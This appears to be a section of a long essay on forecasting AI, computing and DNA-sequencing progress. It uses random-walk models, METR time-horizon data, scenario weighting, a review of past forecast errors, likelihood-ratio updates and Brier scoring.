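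Plesa's example of success is the study of nerve impulses. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that still predict these impulses, after using a device that continuously measured and controlled a cell's voltage. Voltage is only one of the thousands of variables that describe a cell. If Plesa is right, biology will speed up when such instruments appear for other variables, and AI spending may do little to change when that happens. But AI could help design the instruments, which would make the delay shorter than past experience suggests.

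Institutions are another constraint, and Albergotti wants regulatory reform to make drug development faster and cheaper. He contrasts his optimism with the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology", a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. The passage he quotes is about governance, but if AI also spreads like a normal technology, hospitals, regulators and drug companies will take years to reorganise around it. Biology's speed-up could then trail AI's by more than the three years that version 3 allows.

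## Making the forecast and scoring it

A useful forecast gives a central estimate and a range, and the forecaster can show how often ranges made the same way have contained the actual outcome. Farmer and Lafond (2015) offer a simple method for doing this in *How predictable is technological progress?* and test it on the prices of 53 technologies.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond assume that the logarithm of a price changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

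yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The fixed amount μ is the drift, or growth rate, of the series. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is its yearly volatility. In a random walk, the gain from an unusually good year is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value and adds μ for each year ahead. An ordinary trend line treats that gain as temporary, with the price returning to the line afterward. The yearly changes add up to the total change, so the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values.

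For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the variance of the error is roughly

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the τ future shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which has a variance of K²/m, and this term grows with τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. Because K is also an estimate, the range comes from Student's t distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution when m is small.

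To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond went back to each past year in their data, fitted the method to the five latest yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond put this down to correlated shocks, meaning that a good year tends to follow a good year. They measure the correlation with a parameter θ, which changes the variance to

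K² · [(1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

A θ of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every forecast distance. That value was chosen to fit the same errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a test on new technologies would be. The study also left out 13 of its original 66 technologies because they showed no clear improvement. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to leave out, so the method is probably too optimistic about a technology that might stall. More than 11 years ahead, progress did tend to be slower than forecast.

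### Three series, three years ahead

METR's time horizon can serve as the AI series. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses estimates from METR's older task suite for the earliest AI systems, and the table does the same. The table gives growth in doublings.

| End of February | Longest 50% time horizon | Doublings in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| 2020 | 2 seconds | 0 |
| 2021 | 9 seconds | 2.2 |
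| 2022 | 9 seconds | 0 |
| 2023 | 36 seconds | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.5 minutes | 2.5 |
| 2025 | 1 hour | 4.1 |
| 2026 | 12 hours | 3.6 |

The seven changes average 2.06 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 1.59. Three years of drift add 6.2 doublings to the 12 hours of February 2026, which gives a central forecast of about 870 hours for February 2029, or five months of full-time work. The simple formula gives a variance of 1.59² × (3 + 9/7), or about 10.9, and a standard deviation of 3.3 doublings. With seven changes, 80% of the t distribution lies within 1.44 standard deviations of the center, or 4.75 doublings. The 80% range therefore runs from 1/27 of the central forecast to 27 times it.

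Farmer and Lafond's table gives the volatility of the prices of transistors and DNA sequencing, so the same calculation works for all three fields.

| Series | Yearly changes | K, in doublings | 80% range, simple formula | 80% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a transistor | 37 | 0.35 | 1.8 times either way | 2 times |
| Price of DNA sequencing | 12 | 1.2 | 9 times | 16 times |
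| AI time horizon | 7 | 1.6 | 27 times | 61 times |

The AI range is the widest because the series is short and volatile. Fast-improving technologies are usually volatile. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility, K, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement on a natural-log scale. The time horizon improves by 1.43 a year on that scale, so their formula gives a K of 1.10, the same value as the seven changes in the table give. The match is partly luck, since no technology in their data improved nearly as fast, but AI progress seems no more erratic than expected for its speed.

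The central forecast is sensitive to the starting year. If the data start in February 2022 instead of 2019, the drift rises to about three doublings a year and the forecast for 2029 rises eightfold, to 6,900 hours.

The formula also treats the latest value as exact. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and that a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". Measurement error adds only about a tenth to the variance three years ahead, but three months ahead it adds more than the random shocks do.

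Sequencing is a hard test of the method because its price began falling much more slowly just after Farmer and Lafond's data end. A genome cost $4,920 in April 2014. Their drift implies a price of about $6 by May 2022, but the actual price was $525. The simple formula's 80% range for that date is $0.10 to $370, which excludes the actual price. Allowing for correlated shocks widens the range to between $0.02 and $1,400, which includes the actual price but is too wide to be useful for planning.

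### Weighting the scenarios

A random walk has one drift, so it can't represent a forecaster's doubt about whether growth will slow, continue or speed up. One way to include that doubt is to weight several scenarios by how well each one's forecasting rule would have done in the past. The next table does this for the time horizon. Each rule forecasts the number of doublings in the next year, using only data from before the forecast.

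| Rule for next year's growth | To Feb 2024 | To Feb 2025 | To Feb 2026 | Sum of squared errors | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier years | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 13.0 | 8% |
| Same as last year | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 57% |
| Half of last year's | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 12.7 | 8% |
| 1.5 times last year's | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27% |
| *Actual growth* | 2.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | | |

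The weight is proportional to exp(−S/2K²), where S is the sum of squared errors and K is the 1.59 doublings calculated above. A stricter test would re-estimate K at each date.

Three test years, all from a period when AI was speeding up, are too few to trust the weights completely. Averaging each weight with an equal share of 25% gives 16%, 41%, 17% and 26%.

The long-run average did worst here. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, by contrast, forecasts improved with more history, up to the 16 years they could check. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but they found the breaks too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts overall. Long histories work for most technologies, but short ones work better just after a real change of pace. A forecaster has to decide which case applies to AI, and the 2024 speed-up favours using a short history.

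The scenarios below start from a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026 and run for two years.

| Scenario | Assumption | Horizon in November 2028 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old pace | Doubles every 7 months | 430 hours | 16% |
| S-curve with an outside ceiling | Levels off at 1,500 hours | 950 hours | 17% |
| Continued exponential | Doubles every 4 months | 2,560 hours | 41% |
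| Further speed-up | Grows 1.5 times as fast from now on | 20,500 hours | 26% |

The ceiling of 1,500 hours comes from the supply of memory chips. If AI uses a fifth of the world's output, as assumed earlier, its computing power can grow fivefold before memory runs out. The horizon has doubled 2.25 times for each doubling in sales of computing power. At that rate, fivefold growth in computing power would multiply the horizon by 5^2.25, or about 37. Better algorithms or new memory factories would raise the ceiling.

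Recent evidence gives reasons to shift the weights in both directions. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle to progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it had no confidence in that conclusion. Cotra calculates that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But OpenAI's records of real research tasks show slow growth at 80% reliability. These arguments roughly cancel, so the weights from past data can stay as they are.

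### How past forecasts fared

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 people, including experts in each subject and "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate predictions). On the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than they expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters' predictions were further off than the experts', according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

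For 2025, forecasts of AI benchmark scores were instead too high, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much as a result. Cotra's forecasts for that year, which she scored on her blog Planned Obsolescence, were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue.

She then missed in the opposite direction. In January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and by November the leading systems were at about 40. Her range of 15 to 40 hours spanned 1.4 doublings. The random walk gives a range of 3.1 doublings at the same confidence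 level one year ahead, so a forecaster using it would have been less surprised.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025 and later graded its predictions for that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario. The grade varied by measure, and one of the graders said in a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario. The score for how much AI speeds up research was low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of how much AI was helping at the outset.

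By November 2026 Zvi judged METR's findings at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the same scenario, while Naam calculated that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks by more than 100 times. Zvi also recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, compared with METR's estimate of about two.

Official forecasts of solar power show a much more consistent error. According to pv magazine, a study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 found that the International Energy Agency (IEA) was mostly right about total energy demand but greatly underestimated solar power. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each year the IEA raised the starting point to match the latest data, then assumed that yearly installations would stay at that level. In early 2016 it expected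 about 50 gigawatts of new capacity a year, followed by a decline, according to Business Insider. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that in 2021 the IEA raised its short-term forecast for wind and solar by another 25%.

The IEA based these scenarios on the policies governments had announced, so they were not quite predictions. But if a forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, ten in a row should all be too low only about one time in a thousand. Overlapping forecasts make such a run somewhat more likely, but a check of earlier editions would still have exposed the problem within a few years. Experts can also be too optimistic about a technology. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

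AI forecasts have been too high at some times and too low at others, so the remedy is to widen the range rather than move its centre. For solar power, the remedy was to drop the assumption that growth was about to stop.

Such biases are easier to find when a panel answers the same question repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about METR's time horizon in 2026 and repeated a question from its first survey in 2025. If a panel's answers move in the same direction in every survey, the panel is updating too slowly.

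### Probabilities for the four versions

The same tools apply to version 3 of the question, which is whether all three fields began a lasting speed-up between 2024 and 2026. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each depends on judgements that readers can replace with their own.

AI has to meet three conditions. The break must fall in the window (85% likely, because the estimated interval starts in 2023). Growth must be at least 1.5 times as fast afterwards (90%). That pace must also last through 2028 without a larger bend after 2026 (85%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 65% chance that AI meets all three.

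For computing, performance per chip has grown 1.6-fold a year, or 0.47 on a natural-log scale, and has to grow by at least 0.705 a year after the break. Noise alone could produce the extra 0.235. When shocks are correlated, a three-year average misses the true rate by about 1.4·K/√3, which is 0.19 using the transistor price's K of 0.24. The chance that noise produces a rise of at least 0.235 is then about 11%. The break must also fall in the right three years out of about eight, which lowers the chance to 4%. Faster recent gains in performance per dollar suggest that a real speed-up is possible, so 10% is a reasonable total.

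Sequencing prices now fall by about 0.25 a year on the same scale and would have to fall by 0.37. They have been so volatile that noise alone would produce a fall that large about 40% of the time. Multiplying that 40% by three years out of eight gives 15%.

If the fields were independent, the probability of version 3 would be 0.65 × 0.10 × 0.15, or about 1%. But a single driver, such as AI that speeds up chip design and laboratory work, could affect all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a driver exists. The table gives each field's overall probability, then in brackets its probability with and without the driver.

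| Version | Computing | AI | Biotechnology | If independent | With a possible shared driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All growing exponentially | 90% (100, 88) | 95% (100, 94) | 50% (75, 44) | 43% | 44% |
| 2. All have sped up | 15% (40, 9) | 75% (90, 71) | 35% (60, 29) | 4% | 6% |
| 3. All sped up in the window | 10% (30, 5) | 65% (85, 60) | 15% (35, 10) | 1% | 2% |
| 4. Common cause | | | | 0% | 1.8% |

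For version 3, the calculation is

0.2 × (0.30 × 0.85 × 0.35) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.60 × 0.10) = 0.018 + 0.002 = 0.020

The shared driver doubles the probability of version 3 without changing any single field's chance. It barely changes version 1, because two of the three fields are almost certain to pass. However strongly the fields depend on each other, the joint probability cannot exceed that of the least likely field, which is 10% for version 3. If the AI boom instead drew money away from biotechnology, the joint probability would fall below 1%.

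Version 4 follows from the same numbers. The driver accounts for 0.018 of the 0.020, so if all three fields speed up in the window, the chance that they share a cause is about 88%. This assumes that if a driver exists, it caused the speed-ups, so 0.018 is slightly too high.

### Observations that should change the forecast

The size of an update depends on how much more likely an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. This is the likelihood ratio, and

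new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose performance per chip has a 60% chance of doubling in 2027 if computing will pass the test and a 15% chance if it won't. If the doubling happens, computing's odds of passing rise by a factor of 4 (60% divided by 15%), from 0.11 to 0.44, so its probability of passing rises from 10% to 31%.

| Observation | Estimate it affects | Likelihood ratio | Before | After |
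|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip in new AI supercomputers doubles in 2027 | Computing passes | 4 | 10% | 31% |
| The lowest list price for sequencing halves in 2027 | Biotechnology passes | 4 | 15% | 41% |
| The ECI rises by less than 8 points in 2027 | AI passes | 1/4 | 65% | 32% |
| Outside evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace at a second company | Weight of a further speed-up | 2 | 26% | 41% |

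If the first two happened together, the independent estimate for version 3 would rise from 1% to about 8%.

For measured series, the forecaster can calculate the likelihood ratio. By November 2027 the horizon should be about 320 hours if it keeps doubling every four months and about 130 if it returns to a seven-month pace, a gap of 1.3 doublings. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about one doubling. A measurement of 130 hours would be exp(1.3²/2), or 2.3, times as likely under the slower pace, which would raise the slower scenario from 28% to 47% of the two scenarios' combined weight. By June the gap would be only 0.75 doublings and the ratio 1.3, so one disappointing result in the first half of the year should change the forecast very little.

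A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. After METR's report on Anthropic, several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates for advanced AI earlier. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks these updates were mostly overdue, because AI companies had already described their faster pace publicly. Someone who had believed the companies should have changed their forecast only slightly when METR confirmed it.

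### Scoring

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse.

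The next table shows the average score over the four versions for two forecasters. The first gives the probabilities above (44%, 6%, 2% and 2%), and the second, an invented proponent, gives 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%.

| Outcome | Forecaster | Proponent |
|---|---|---|
| No version is true | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Only version 1 is true | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| All four are true | 0.78 | 0.26 |

Some leaderboards rescale the score. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, uses a Brier Index on which 50% matches coin-flip guessing and 100% is perfect foresight, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The rescaling doesn't change anyone's rank.

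A single unlikely event is a poor test of a forecaster's skill. If version 3 turns out to be false, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025, a difference too small to show who understood the subject better. The three fields therefore also need separate scores, which test the 65%, 10% and 15% directly.

The question also resolves only in June 2029. Good Judgment points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly short-term, so a good score there may not carry over to forecasts several years ahead. A forecaster can add questions that resolve each year, such as whether the ECI will gain at least 14 points in 2027, and can turn numerical forecasts into yes-or-no questions. For example, the scenarios above give a 67% chance that the time horizon will exceed 1,500 hours by November 2028. That forecast would score 0.11 if it does and 0.45 if it doesn't.
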